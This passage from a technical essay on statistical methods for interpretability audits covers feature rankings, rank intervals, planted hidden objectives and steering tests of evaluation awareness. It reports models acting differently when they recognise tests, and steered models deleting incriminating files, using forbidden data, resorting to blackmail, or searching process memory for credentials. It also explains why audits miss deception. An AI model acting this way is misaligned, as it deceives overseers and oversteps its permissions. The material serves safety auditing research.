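In genetics, "a similar population" means people who exist independently of the study, but there is no natural population of blackmail scenarios to sample. Auditors write the scenarios or have a language model write them, so they also choose the population that the average describes. A thousand new prompts from the same generator can give a very precise result for that generator's style of prompt but little information about real use. Because prompts are easy to generate, it is also tempting to keep adding data until a feature passes, so the auditor should fix the number of prompts in advance.

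Wu and Che handle this by limiting their claim. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found a group of features related to political framing, such as justifying emergency powers on grounds of public order. They describe the finding as relative to four reference models and the prompts they tested, rather than as a general property of the model. An auditor can do the same by describing the scenario families in the sentence that states the result.

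Language models also change far faster than human genes do. Geneticists can still test a variant found in 2007 in any new sample, but a new language model usually comes with a new dictionary of features, which has no obvious counterpart to feature 500 in last year's dictionary.

Wu and Che propose a shared dictionary, or atlas, to solve this. They train it on four models together and then keep it fixed. To add another model, they fit only a new set of directions, one for each existing feature, so each feature keeps its number and label. This would make it much easier to test the "same" feature in a later model. But when the atlas was applied to a model it hadn't been trained on, it left 59% of the variance unexplained in Mistral-7B and 73% in Qwen2.5-7B. Each feature's activity also comes from the four reference models as they process the text, so two snapshots of a new model would have identical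 feature activity and differ only in their directions. An auditor therefore couldn't use the atlas to repeat Anthropic's comparison of feature activity before and after training.

Wu and Che trained a second dictionary on what the atlas misses. When they trained hidden objectives into the two models, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, the feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three seeds for each model. This is encouraging evidence that a top rank can survive retraining, at least for a behaviour researchers added on purpose. But each new model needs its own second dictionary, so the features most specific to that model have no fixed identity that carries over to the next.

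## How to put an interval on a rank, and what absence from the list shows

A feature can pass every test on fresh prompts and still have a very uncertain rank. An interval on the rank shows how uncertain it is. The same calculations help with claims of absence, since they show which features ranked outside the top ten could have a true rank within it.

### Why a rank is less certain than a score

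Suppose 41 features have true scores spaced 0.01 apart, from 0.60 to 1.00, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.05. The middle feature ranks 21st, with a true score of 0.80. Its measured score will usually be within 0.10 of that, an error of at most 12.5%. But ten features on each side also have true scores within 0.10 of 0.80, so the middle feature could rank anywhere from about 11th to 31st.

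Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, warned about this when the British government began publishing rankings of schools and hospitals. They compared 75 schools and colleges by their students' exam results at 18, adjusted for earlier results. About two thirds of the pairs were too close to separate. They concluded that such rankings could serve "as screening instruments, but not as definitive judgments on individual institutions". Defenders of feature rankings describe them in the same way.

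### Rank intervals from pairwise comparisons

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, build an interval for each rank by counting which other candidates are clearly higher or lower. For features, the method works as follows:

1. For every pair of features, compute the difference between their scores and the standard error of that difference.
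2. Find a critical value $c$ such that, in 95% of datasets, every estimated difference is within $c$ standard errors of the true one.
3. For each feature, count the features that are higher by more than $c$ standard errors ($a$) and those that are lower by more than $c$ standard errors ($b$).
4. With $N$ features in total, the rank interval runs from $a+1$ to $N-b$.

If $a$ features are truly higher than a given feature, its best possible rank is $a+1$, and if $b$ are truly lower, its worst possible rank among $N$ features is $N-b$. All the intervals are correct together unless any comparison is wrong, which happens in at most 5% of datasets.

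Suppose five features have the scores below, each with an independent standard error of 0.05. The standard error of a difference is $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.05^2} \approx 0.071$. For the ten pairs among five features, $c$ is 2.73, so two scores must differ by at least 0.193.

| Feature | Score | Clearly higher features | Clearly lower features | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 2 | 1–3 |
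| B | 0.84 | 0 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 0.80 | 0 | 2 | 1–3 |
| D | 0.55 | 3 | 0 | 4–5 |
| E | 0.50 | 3 | 0 | 4–5 |

The data clearly separate the top three features from the bottom two, but give very little evidence about the order within each group. An auditor who reports that A ranked first should add that B or C could actually be the highest.

A feature's rank can be uncertain even if its own score is precise. Mogstad and colleagues give an example with five areas of the United States, ranked by how well children from poor families do as adults. Albany came last with a score of 0.331 and a standard error of only 0.002. But its rank interval is 4 to 5, because Jordan, in fourth place with 0.413, has a standard error of 0.050, and its true score might be lower than Albany's. In the same way, one rarely active feature with a noisy score can widen the rank intervals of many precisely measured features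 in a dictionary.

The method also becomes less informative as the number of candidates grows. Mogstad and colleagues obtained narrow intervals for the 50 most populous commuting zones, but much wider ones when they included all the zones or ranked smaller areas such as counties. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, which raises $c$ from 2.73 to about 7.4. With the same standard errors as before, two scores would have to differ by 0.52 for one to be clearly ahead, so feature A would be clearly ahead only of features scoring below 0.38.

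If an auditor cares about only one feature and named it before seeing the scores, only the comparisons with that feature matter. The critical value is then about 4.8 for a million features, and the necessary difference is 0.34. This narrower interval isn't valid for a feature the auditor picked because it ranked first.

### Why bootstrapping the ranks fails near ties

It seems simpler to bootstrap the prompts and report the range that contains the middle 95% of a feature's ranks. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter suggested such intervals from bootstrapped or simulated rankings, and the OECD has used a bootstrap for the "range of ranks" in its PISA school tests. The method can fail badly when several features have nearly the same true score.

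Suppose 999 features have the same true score and one more has a slightly higher score, so its true rank is first. With a realistic number of prompts, its observed rank is about equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000, and chance spreads the observed scores over about 6.5 standard errors. The bootstrap starts from these observed scores, so it treats the spread as real differences between the features. If the best feature came 500th in the observed data, it will almost never come first in the resampled data, and the interval will leave out its true rank. An interval meant to contain the true rank in 95% of datasets would contain it in only about 1%.

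Mogstad and colleagues prove that the coverage of the bootstrap interval for a tied candidate falls toward zero as the number of tied candidates grows. Hall and Miller (2009) found in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* that when rank intervals are very long, the standard bootstrap gets their order of magnitude right but not their exact length. Drawing fewer prompts than the original number in each repetition can help, but someone has to decide how many.

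Most features in a dictionary hardly change between two snapshots, so near ties are normal. Ranks can jump when two features are nearly tied, so the middle 95% of bootstrapped ranks shouldn't be treated as a confidence interval, though instability in those ranks is still a useful warning. The bootstrap does work for finding the critical value $c$ in the pairwise method, because differences between scores don't jump at near ties. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes free software that does this by simulation. It draws random errors with the same variances and correlations as the scores, records the largest standardised difference in each draw, and uses the 95th percentile of those differences as $c$.

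### Features measured on the same prompts

The example with five features assumed independent errors, but auditors nearly always score all features on the same prompts. If a long or strange prompt raises two features together, much of the error cancels when one subtracts one score from the other. The standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{ij} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_i^2 + \mathrm{SE}_j^2 - 2\,r_{ij}\,\mathrm{SE}_i\,\mathrm{SE}_j},$$

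where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the two features' values across prompts. The auditor doesn't need to estimate the correlation separately. It is enough to subtract one feature's value from the other's on every prompt, and then divide the standard deviation of these differences by $\sqrt{n}$.

If every pair in the example had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of a difference would fall from 0.071 to 0.032, and two scores would need to differ by only 0.086. A would then be clearly above C, and the rank intervals would become 1–2 for A, 1–3 for B and 2–3 for C, while D and E would stay at 4–5. Pairing can also widen the intervals, because a negative correlation increases the standard error. This could happen with two features that respond to different kinds of prompts, such as emails and code.

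*Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) applies this idea to the importance of input variables in predictive models. Its algorithm needs only a table with one row per observation and one column per variable. It runs a paired t-test on every pair of columns, corrects for the number of tests, and counts the significant results as above. In the paper's simulations, a plain bootstrap of the ranks fell below the required coverage in some conditions. The pairwise method was too cautious, covering all the true ranks in almost 100% of datasets when the target was 90%.

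The rows can also be separate training runs. Neuhof and Benjamini retrained a model that predicts reoffending and treated each version's scores as one row. An auditor could do the same with several fine-tuning runs to support a claim about harmful fine-tuning in general.

Two of their results suggest problems for large dictionaries. The intervals lost their coverage guarantee when the scores had an extremely long tail, as the scores of sparse features often do. In a model with 118 input variables, 31 had an importance of exactly zero, so each of them got an interval from 88th to 118th place. Hundreds of thousands of features in a dictionary could be tied like this.

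Neuhof and Benjamini suggest filtering out the unimportant variables first. For features, a simple rule would be to keep only those active on at least ten prompts. The rule also removes features that were inactive on every prompt tested, whose estimated standard error is zero even though they might be active on other prompts. But it may remove rare features that an auditor would want to know about, so the report should include the number removed.

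### Is first place secure?

A complete set of rank intervals answers far more questions than most audits ask. If the auditor only wants to know whether the top feature really has the highest true score, there is a much cheaper test. When all standard errors are equal and the errors are independent, it is enough to compare the winner with the runner-up:

$$\frac{x_{(1)} - x_{(2)}}{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}} \ge 1.96.$$

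To pass the test, the top feature must lead the runner-up by 2.8 standard errors of a score, whether there are five features or a million. Adding more features with no effect raises the highest score, but it raises the second highest almost as much. Among a million such features, the average lead is only about 0.2 standard errors. The test errs most often when two tied features are far above the rest, and in that case it makes a mistake exactly 5% of the time.

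In the example, A leads B by 0.06, or 0.85 standard errors of the difference, so first place isn't secure. If the measured lead stayed at 0.06, A would pass with 5.3 times as many prompts. But even if the true difference is 0.06, the measured lead would fall short about half the time at that sample size, and an 80% chance of passing would take 11 times as many prompts as in the example. The true difference may well be smaller, since A probably came first partly by luck.

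*Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) shows that comparing only the top two candidates doesn't work when standard errors differ. In its example of five candidates, the one with the highest true score is measured very noisily and the other four very precisely. When the noisy one happens to land in fourth or fifth place, the observed winner may be far ahead of the runner-up. The simple test therefore gives the wrong winner in at least 34.4% of datasets. In one such case, comparing the top two gave a p-value of $2 \times 10^{-9}$, while the correct p-value was 0.42.

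An auditor can check whether first place is secure by comparing the winner with every other candidate and using the smallest lead, measured in standard errors of the difference. Suppose the winner scores 0.90 and the runner-up 0.80, both with a standard error of 0.02. The winner leads the runner-up by 3.5 standard errors. But if a rarely active feature scores 0.60 with a standard error of 0.25, the winner leads it by only 1.2, so first place isn't secure.

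*Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (Sood, 2025) extends the test to correlated scores and to a whole top-$k$ list. The list contains the right features, in any order, if every feature on it is at least 1.96 standard errors of the difference above every feature outside it. With $k$ fixed at three in advance, the example passes because the closest such pair, C and D, is 3.5 standard errors apart. For a top ten out of a million features, the auditor needs about ten million comparisons instead of 500 billion. The method also gives a lower limit for the true gap between the lowest feature on the list and the highest one outside it.

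Few top-ten lists of features would pass the test, however. Among a million features with no effect, the tenth-highest score is typically only about 0.02 standard errors above the eleventh. A list passes only if it ends at a clear gap in the scores, and the guarantee no longer holds if the auditor chooses $k$ after looking for that gap.

The error rate in Sood's test applies to the specific features on the list, which is the kind of guarantee someone reading a single audit needs.

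Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test the ranks in order. They compare first place with everything below it, then second place with everything below that, and stop at the first failure. The data support the order of the places that pass. When they applied this to SHAP scores on data about German borrowers, they usually verified only first place at the 5% level, and for over a quarter of the borrowers they couldn't verify even that.

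Goldwasser and Hooker's method assumes independent scores. Its error rates stayed below the target even in experiments with mild correlation, but Sood's version is safer for features measured on the same prompts. Goldwasser and Hooker also point out that adding data and repeating an ordinary test until it succeeds is invalid, because each attempt is another chance of a false success. An auditor who wants to add prompts until first place is secure needs a test designed for repeated testing, which they provide.

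### How often is a feature in the top ten?

Auditors can check with little computation how reliably a single feature ranks near the top. If they have 400 prompts, they can divide them into ten batches of 40, rank all features on each batch, and count how often the feature makes the top ten. The batches don't overlap, so this avoids the bootstrap's repeated use of the same data. Eight successes out of ten give an estimated rate of 80%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 97%. This rate describes rankings based on 40 prompts, and a ranking based on all 400 should be more stable. Auditors should choose the feature before looking at the batches.

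The other check is whether a feature could belong in the true top ten. The data exclude it only if ten or more features are clearly higher. Mogstad and colleagues group the candidates that aren't excluded into a confidence set for the top places. For their five American areas, the set for the top two has four members. In the example with features A to E, it contains A, B and C.

Such a set can be much longer than the list. Suppose again that a million features have independent standard errors of 0.05 and that the tenth-highest score is 0.80. The set then includes every feature scoring above 0.28. Before an auditor can say that the true top ten contains no deception feature, somebody has to read the labels of all the features in the set.

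### What geneticists do with ranks

Geneticists use ranks mainly to choose variants for the second stage of a study. They can test each variant in three ways, suited to dominant, recessive and intermediate effects, but they don't know beforehand which is best. In *Robust ranks of true associations in genome-wide case-control association studies*, Zheng, Joo and colleagues (2007) therefore ranked variants by several tests together or by a test that works reasonably well in all three cases. An auditor who doesn't know whether activation difference or attribution suits a behaviour better could combine the two in a similar way.

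Genome-wide association studies do not routinely report rank intervals. Geneticists judge a variant by whether it passes a fixed threshold and replicates, so it matters little whether it ranked fourth or ninth. Auditors can often avoid rank intervals too, by making claims about scores instead of ranks. But geneticists have also calculated how high true associations tend to rank, and auditors need the same kind of calculation to interpret a feature's absence from the list.

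### The chance of missing a real effect

Suppose a dictionary has a million features with no real change and one deception feature that really did become more active. The cut-off for the top ten is then about 4.26 standard errors, so if the deception feature's true increase is $\mu$ standard errors, its chance of making the list is about

$$\Phi(\mu - 4.26).$$

A feature with a true increase of 3 standard errors has a 10% chance of appearing on the list, even though that increase would be quite convincing for a feature the auditor had named beforehand. With four times as many prompts, the same increase equals 6 standard errors, and the chance rises to 96%.

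| True increase, in standard errors | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 10% | 24% | 46% |
| 4 | 40% | 61% | 82% |
| 6 | 96% | 99% | 99.8% |

Reading a hundred times as many labels raises the chance of finding the feature from 10% to 46%, which helps much less than using four times as many prompts.

The table is too optimistic for most real audits because many other features really change too. Suppose 50 features for document formatting each rise by 1.0 and the deception feature rises by 0.5. As prompts are added, the chance that the deception feature appears in the top ten falls toward zero, so its absence is not evidence about whether it rose. This may matter for Anthropic's remark that no deception features changed in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because formatting features filled many places on Anthropic's lists.

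A concept can also be spread over many features. If 20 deception features each rise by one standard error, the chance that any reaches the top ten is about 1%. But if their errors are independent, their average rises by 4.5 of its own standard errors, which is easy to detect. This only works if the auditor chooses the 20 features before seeing the scores.

### From absence to an upper limit

Auditors can make a much stronger statement by looking up the relevant features directly. They choose, say, five deception features before the comparison and report an upper limit on how much each one increased. They set each limit at the observed increase plus 2.33 standard errors, so that all five limits hold at once with 95% confidence. A feature with an observed increase of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.06 has an upper limit of 0.16. If the auditors had decided that an increase of 0.10 would be worrying,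 this result doesn't rule one out. With four times as many prompts and the same observed increase, the limit would be 0.09, and they could say that any increase in this feature was too small to worry about on this kind of prompt.

This calculation fails for features that were rarely or never active. If a deception feature is active on one relevant prompt in a hundred, there is a 64% chance that it is inactive on all 44 prompts. Its score, estimated standard error and upper limit would then all be zero. When a feature is inactive on all $n$ prompts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it is active on fewer than about $3/n$ of such prompts. This limit is about 7% for 44 prompts, and lowering it to 1% takes 300 prompts. The auditor should therefore also check that the chosen features respond to texts with obvious deception.

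### When the dictionary lacks the feature

If the dictionary has no feature for the concept, using more prompts won't help. This is a realistic possibility, because dictionaries leave part of the model's activity unexplained and retraining a dictionary can replace many of its features.

An auditor can check whether any single dictionary feature captures deception by collecting matched pairs of deceptive and honest texts. The auditor uses half of the pairs to find the feature that best separates the two kinds of text, and to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's activations. The auditor then tests both on the other half, because the best of a million features will always look good on the texts used to select it. If the probe sorts 95% of the new texts correctly and the best feature only 60%, the model has the information but no single feature captures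 it well. The auditor can then measure how much the activations moved along the probe's direction between the two snapshots, without using the dictionary.

The probe may still miss cases where the model itself misleads its user, which is the kind of deception that matters. Texts about lying characters are easy to collect, but a feature or probe that recognises them may not be active in those cases.

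An audit can report a deception feature only if the dictionary has a suitable feature, that feature reaches the top ten, and its label lets a reader recognise it. Suppose that deception did increase inside the model, and that the chances of these three steps succeeding are 70%, 10% and 80%. The audit would then report a deception feature only 5.6% of the time, since $0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.056$. If an auditor thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of such an increase, a list without a deception feature should lower this only to 19%. With four times the prompts, the same result would lower it to about 10%. Better ranking alone can't lower it much further, because the audit would still miss 44% of real increases through gaps in the dictionary and unclear labels.

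### Planting a feature to see whether the audit finds it

These percentages would be guesses in a real audit, but auditors can measure some of them by planting an effect of known size and checking whether it ranks near the top. This test has several versions, and the more realistic ones take more work.

The test that takes the least work plants an effect in the scores. The auditor picks a few hundred features that are active about as often as the known deception features. For each one, they raise its activity by a fixed amount on the prompts where it is active in the later snapshot, rank the dictionary again, and record whether the feature made the top ten. Repeating this with increases of several sizes shows how large an increase has to be for the audit to find it 80% of the time. Unlike the table above, the result includes competition from the real changes, but it assumes that the dictionary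 has the feature.

The auditor can also test the dictionary by taking a direction for deception from a probe, adding it to the later snapshot's activations on some of the prompts, and running the result through the dictionary. If no recognisable feature rises even when the addition is large, the dictionary can't represent that direction well. Some additions should be similar in size to the changes that occur on real deceptive texts, because almost any method can find a huge change.

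The most complete test is to train a model to have the unwanted behaviour and give it to auditors who don't know what that behaviour is. This also tests the people or models that read the list, who can miss things too. In *AuditBench*, agents saw a relevant feature but never checked for the cheating it pointed to. The auditors should also receive some models with no planted behaviour, since a team that reports deception in every model would find every planted case.

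Wu and Che's planted objectives ranked first in all six of their runs, but even if the runs were fully independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%. An audit would have to find 59 planted behaviours in a row to show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 95% of such behaviours.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually train them in with many similar examples, which may produce one strong, distinct change, while a tendency that develops during ordinary training could be weaker and spread over many features. A failed test is therefore more informative than a successful one. If the audit can't find planted deception, its failure to find any in the real model is very weak evidence that the model has none.

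## Testing top features by steering the model

Because a feature can become more active without influencing what the model does, auditors often follow a ranking with steering. They add or subtract a top feature's direction while the model writes new answers, and count how often the bad behaviour occurs. In the usual version, the activation at each token becomes

$$a'_t = a_t + \alpha\, d_i,$$

where the strength $\alpha$ is negative if the auditors want to suppress the feature. If the behaviour changes by more than chance would explain, pushing along this direction caused the change.

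Dupre la Tour and Mossing added features to a well-behaved model to test whether each one can produce misbehaviour. They also suppressed features in a misaligned model to test whether its misbehaviour depends on them. An auditor who wants to explain a model's behaviour needs the second test, because a feature that is never active on realistic prompts could easily pass the first.

### When steering is an independent check

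Steering gives a second measurement of a feature, but it can repeat some of the ranking's errors. The model generates new answers during steering, so a few odd completions that raised a feature's rank don't affect the steering result. But if auditors steer on the same prompts they used for the ranking, a feature that matters only on those prompts will score well both times.

Whoever grades the answers shouldn't know which feature produced them. The auditors can mix steered, control and unsteered answers and remove the labels. If the grader is automatic, its grades also need to be checked against people's. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared an automatic grader with three human raters. The grader's macro-F1 was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement, so they treated the results that relied on it only as descriptive.

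### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic suppressed 14 directions that might represent the model's recognition that it is being tested. Four were the features singled out from the top-ten lists. Six were features found in ad hoc searches, for instance among those active while the model remarked that it was being tested. Each of the last four was the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

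On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 features made the model say less often that it was being tested. Suppressing some of them also led the model to take misaligned actions, which it never did without steering.

| Test | Unsteered answers that mention testing | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, best direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
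| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The honeypot test had 100 prompts, with one answer each. For 8 misaligned answers, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5% to 15.2%. Anthropic notes that the steered model still did no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of cases, but the interval is too wide to show that the steered model did better.

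The 8% is also the highest of 14 results. If suppressing a direction were as likely to prevent a misaligned action as to cause one, the probability that eight changes would all be for the worse would be 1/256. With 14 directions, the chance that at least one would produce this result could be as high as 14/256, or 5.5%. For nine changes, it could be as high as 2.7%. The highest result is therefore only borderline evidence by itself, but suppressing other directions also caused misaligned actions, which strengthens the overall case.

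Anthropic tuned the steering strengths by hand to make the effects as visible as possible without seriously degrading the answers, and left out transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. This is another selection step, and it can inflate the measured effect. If a direction causes misaligned actions 4% of the time at each of five strengths, and each strength is tested on 100 prompts with independent errors, the highest of the five measured rates would average about 6%. Anthropic says that more systematic ways of choosing the strength would increase confidence in such experiments.

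Four of the features came from rankings that included the honeypots, so this test reused prompts from the rankings. In a more independent experiment, Anthropic suppressed the same directions, more weakly, in 50 longer conversations led by an auditing model. For at least two directions, including "fake or suspicious content", suppression increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were clearly larger than those of random features. In one conversation, the unsteered model refused to train on user data marked "Do Not Use". With "fake or suspicious content" suppressed, it used the data and acknowledged that it was violating the policy.

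It is less clear why suppression has this effect. In one honeypot, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it first, which Anthropic says is unusual for natural misbehaviour. The model may no longer have recognised the test, but Anthropic also considers that steering may have impaired its reasoning. Some directions may also mix test recognition with ethical restraint, so that suppressing them weakens the restraint directly. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, because neither the feature labels nor the contrasting prompts refer to good or bad behaviour.

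*Tim Hua's Shortform* points out that similar steering had little effect on misalignment in the later Claude Opus 4.5, although it again reduced the model's remarks about being tested. Anthropic had stopped training on honeypot-like prompts by then, so the two models may really differ, and the Opus 4.5 result doesn't show that the Sonnet 4.5 result was a fluke.

### What ten random features can show

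Strong steering in almost any direction disturbs a model, so comparing the steered model with the unsteered one is not enough. Anthropic also suppressed ten random features on the honeypots, subtracting vectors of the same length (norm) as for the other SAE features. Suppressing the random features reduced remarks about testing by less than suppressing the others did, and it caused no misaligned actions.

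This is useful evidence against the idea that any disturbance causes misalignment, but ten controls can't establish much about one chosen feature. If $B$ random features serve as controls, and $b$ of them have an effect at least as large as the chosen one, the rank-based p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}.$$

If the chosen feature were no different from the controls, it would be equally likely to take any place among the $B+1$ effects. With ten controls, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/11, or about 0.09, however large the chosen feature's effect is. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 controls, or 279 after correcting for 14 directions, since $0.05/14 = 1/280$. Luo and colleagues wanted a p-value below 0.01 after correcting for three kinds of control. They used 320 controls of each kind because 100 of each couldn't get below 3/101, or about 0.03.

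Comparing groups of features needs fewer controls. Suppose five of Anthropic's ten chosen SAE features had caused at least one misaligned action and none of the ten random ones had. If the two groups were interchangeable, all five would be among the chosen features only 1.6% of the time. The four directions from contrasting prompts can't be included in this comparison, because Anthropic didn't give them the same norm as the random features.

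### OpenAI's best feature and the second round of selection

In Dupre la Tour and Mossing's steering tests, which GPT-5 graded, features on the attribution lists had a larger average effect than those on the activation-difference lists, and more of them were effective. The averages include all 100 features on each list, so they aren't inflated by picking the best one. The researchers also marked the typical range of effects from random features.

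The figures for the best feature need more caution. The "provocative" feature ranked first by attribution and had the strongest steering effect in both studies. It raised misalignment by 53% in the first and undesirable validation of the user's beliefs by 40% in the second. The 53% is presumably percentage points, since the model had shown no misaligned behaviour before steering.

Choosing the best of up to 200 steering results brings back the winner's curse, even if the steering was independent of the ranking. However, the winner's error can't exceed the largest of the 200 errors, which averages about 2.75 standard errors if the errors are independent and normal. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report how many answers they graded per feature. With 100, the standard error at 53% would be 5 points, so selection would add at most about 14 points on average. The inflation should be much smaller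 if the feature was far ahead of the others. Selection could hardly explain the whole effect, but an auditor shouldn't quote 53% as an unbiased estimate.

The second study makes luck an even less likely explanation. If all 200 features were equally good, the one chosen in the first study would have only a 1 in 200 chance of coming first again. However, the researchers noticed the match afterwards and might not have highlighted the feature if it had come thirtieth. The 40% may therefore still need correcting for the choice of the best of 200 features, which would have been unnecessary if they had named the feature in advance. The 40% also concerns a different behaviour, so it doesn't confirm that the effect in the first behaviour is as large as 53%.

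GPT-5 described the steered answers as aggressive and incendiary. A grader that gives lower scores for that tone, regardless of the question, would rank this feature first in both studies. The researchers could test this by having another model rewrite the answers in a calm tone before grading them.

### Better controls

Steering a model along a random direction often changes its output. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tested 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled to the peak activity of real features. Between 40% and 72% passed the study's test for a steering effect. Most of these effects were incoherent, and no random direction brought out the model's usual assistant character, though some real features did. A specific effect chosen in advance is therefore much better evidence than just any visible change in the text.

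Using only one random direction as a control is especially risky because that direction may itself change the behaviour. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that one random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 7.8 percentage points at the highest strength, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 12.9. The chosen direction still outperformed it by 34 points when added. But an eight-point effect, like the one in Sonnet 4.5's honeypots, would have been indistinguishable from this control's effect.

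Random directions can also disturb the model too little to be a fair control. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, strongly suppressing one real feature damaged 12.5% of control tasks, and suppressing three together damaged 20.8%. Steering with random directions of the same size damaged none. The model may be less sensitive to directions it doesn't use. Other real features from the same dictionary, which Anthropic's experiment used, are therefore fairer controls.

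These features should match the tested one in activity as well as norm. Most features in a dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, and suppressing one of those may do less than suppressing a feature that is active throughout. Even then, steering with the same norm may not produce the same size of effect. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that features need different strengths for the same effect, and that a feature's closeness to its neighbours in the dictionary partly predicts the strength it needs.

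Luo and colleagues matched doses by how much steering changes the model's predictions on neutral prompts:

$$\kappa = E_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right].$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The strength of every direction was adjusted until $\kappa$ was between 0.09 and 0.11, without reference to the behaviour being tested. This removes the temptation to tune the strength for a large effect.

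They then compared a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with three kinds of control. The first used random directions. The second used random directions within the eight dimensions in which the model's activations vary most. For the third, they rebuilt the direction from its original pairs of texts after randomly swapping the two texts in each pair. The real direction had an effect of 4.23.

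| Control | Effect exceeded by 5% of controls | Controls with a larger effect than 4.23 | Cosine with the real direction above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Within the main eight dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Swapped pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

The real direction passed against the first two kinds and failed against the third, with a corrected p-value of 0.016, above the limit of 0.01. An auditor who had used only random directions would have been more confident than the evidence justified. But the third comparison may be too strict. All four controls that beat the real direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with it, so they were largely the same direction. Swapping cancels the shared part of the pairs only on average, and what remains can still dominate after rescaling. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the cosine similarities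 between the controls and the tested direction.

An auditor who starts from a ranking can run an equivalent control by applying the whole selection procedure to a harmless contrast. For example, the auditor could rank features by how much they differ between recipes and travel advice, take the top ten, and steer with them on the misalignment tests. This would show whether top-ranked features tend to have strong effects regardless of topic. The formatting features on Anthropic's own lists for Sonnet 4.5 would also make good controls. If suppressing "Colons after JSON field names" also caused misaligned actions, test recognition would be a much less convincing explanation.

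The Claude Mythos Preview card used controls closer to this idea, built from sentence pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Suppressing three directions related to test recognition moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse, while the controls had smaller or nonsignificant effects.

Such harmless pairs don't always have small effects. According to Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a team at the UK's AI Security Institute tried Anthropic's method on the open model GLM-5. A direction built from sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a direction for test recognition. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered toward the bottom shelf, but never did when steered toward the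 top shelf, and in that case it often remarked that it was being tested. The team still thought Anthropic had probably found a real effect, but wanted more work before relying on it.

### A held-out steering run

Controls don't correct for choosing the best feature, layer or strength, so auditors also need to test on held-out prompts. They can follow the procedure for confirming a ranking, with a few additions. They should set each feature's strength on neutral text before comparing the candidates, record the strengths and grading instructions along with the chosen features, and steer with the controls again on the held-out prompts.

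Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, followed a similar plan for seven behaviours in four open models. For sycophancy, for example, Raj used 900 examples to build the direction, 300 to choose the layer and strength, and 300 for the final test. Across all the frozen settings, the effects in the final test had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the original ones. The order of the effects was therefore very stable, but their sizes may still have shrunk, because the rank correlation would be the same if every effect fell by a third.

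Raj also required that steering lower scores on three tests of general ability by no more than a fixed number of percentage points. With a limit of one point, only 37.5% of the settings passed both the behavioural and the ability tests on new data, compared with 72.7% with a limit of three points. Choosing the most effective setting that meets the limit probably favours settings whose damage to general ability was underestimated, which is another case of the winner's curse.

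Detecting rare behaviours requires a fairly large held-out set. Suppose suppressing a feature causes misaligned actions on 4% of prompts and the unsteered model never misbehaves. A one-sided sign test is then significant at the 5% level only if at least five answers are misaligned. This happens 37% of the time with 100 prompts and about 90% of the time with 200.

### Strong steering and changing effects

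In the Mythos Preview investigation, amplifying a feature and suppressing it both reduced the same behavior, a problem that more prompts can't solve. In one coding session, an early version of the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched for them in the memory of a running process. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Amplifying the feature led the model to flag the task as unsafe and refuse, while suppressing it meant that the model no longer considered the search and tried ordinary methods.

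In other cases, moderate amplification increased the misaligned action and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and its wrongness, and that the wrongness has more influence when the feature is very active. An auditor who tests a single strength could therefore miss the effect or get its sign wrong. The directions that caused no misaligned actions in Sonnet 4.5 might have caused some at another strength. Auditors should choose a main strength in advance, test several others, both positive and negative, and report the results for all of them.

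Anthropic also found that a feature's causal effect often changed during post-training, and saw no clear correlation between how much a feature's activity changed and how strongly it affected behaviour. This weakens a common argument that combines ranking with steering. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reasoned that because "Fake or suspicious content" became more active during training and suppressing it increased misbehaviour, its rise was probably partly responsible for the model's better behaviour. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because a feature's contribution also depends on its effect per unit of activity, which can change during training. The early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression than the final model. Auditors who want to explain a change during training should therefore steer both the early and final snapshots.

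### Clear labels and steering effects

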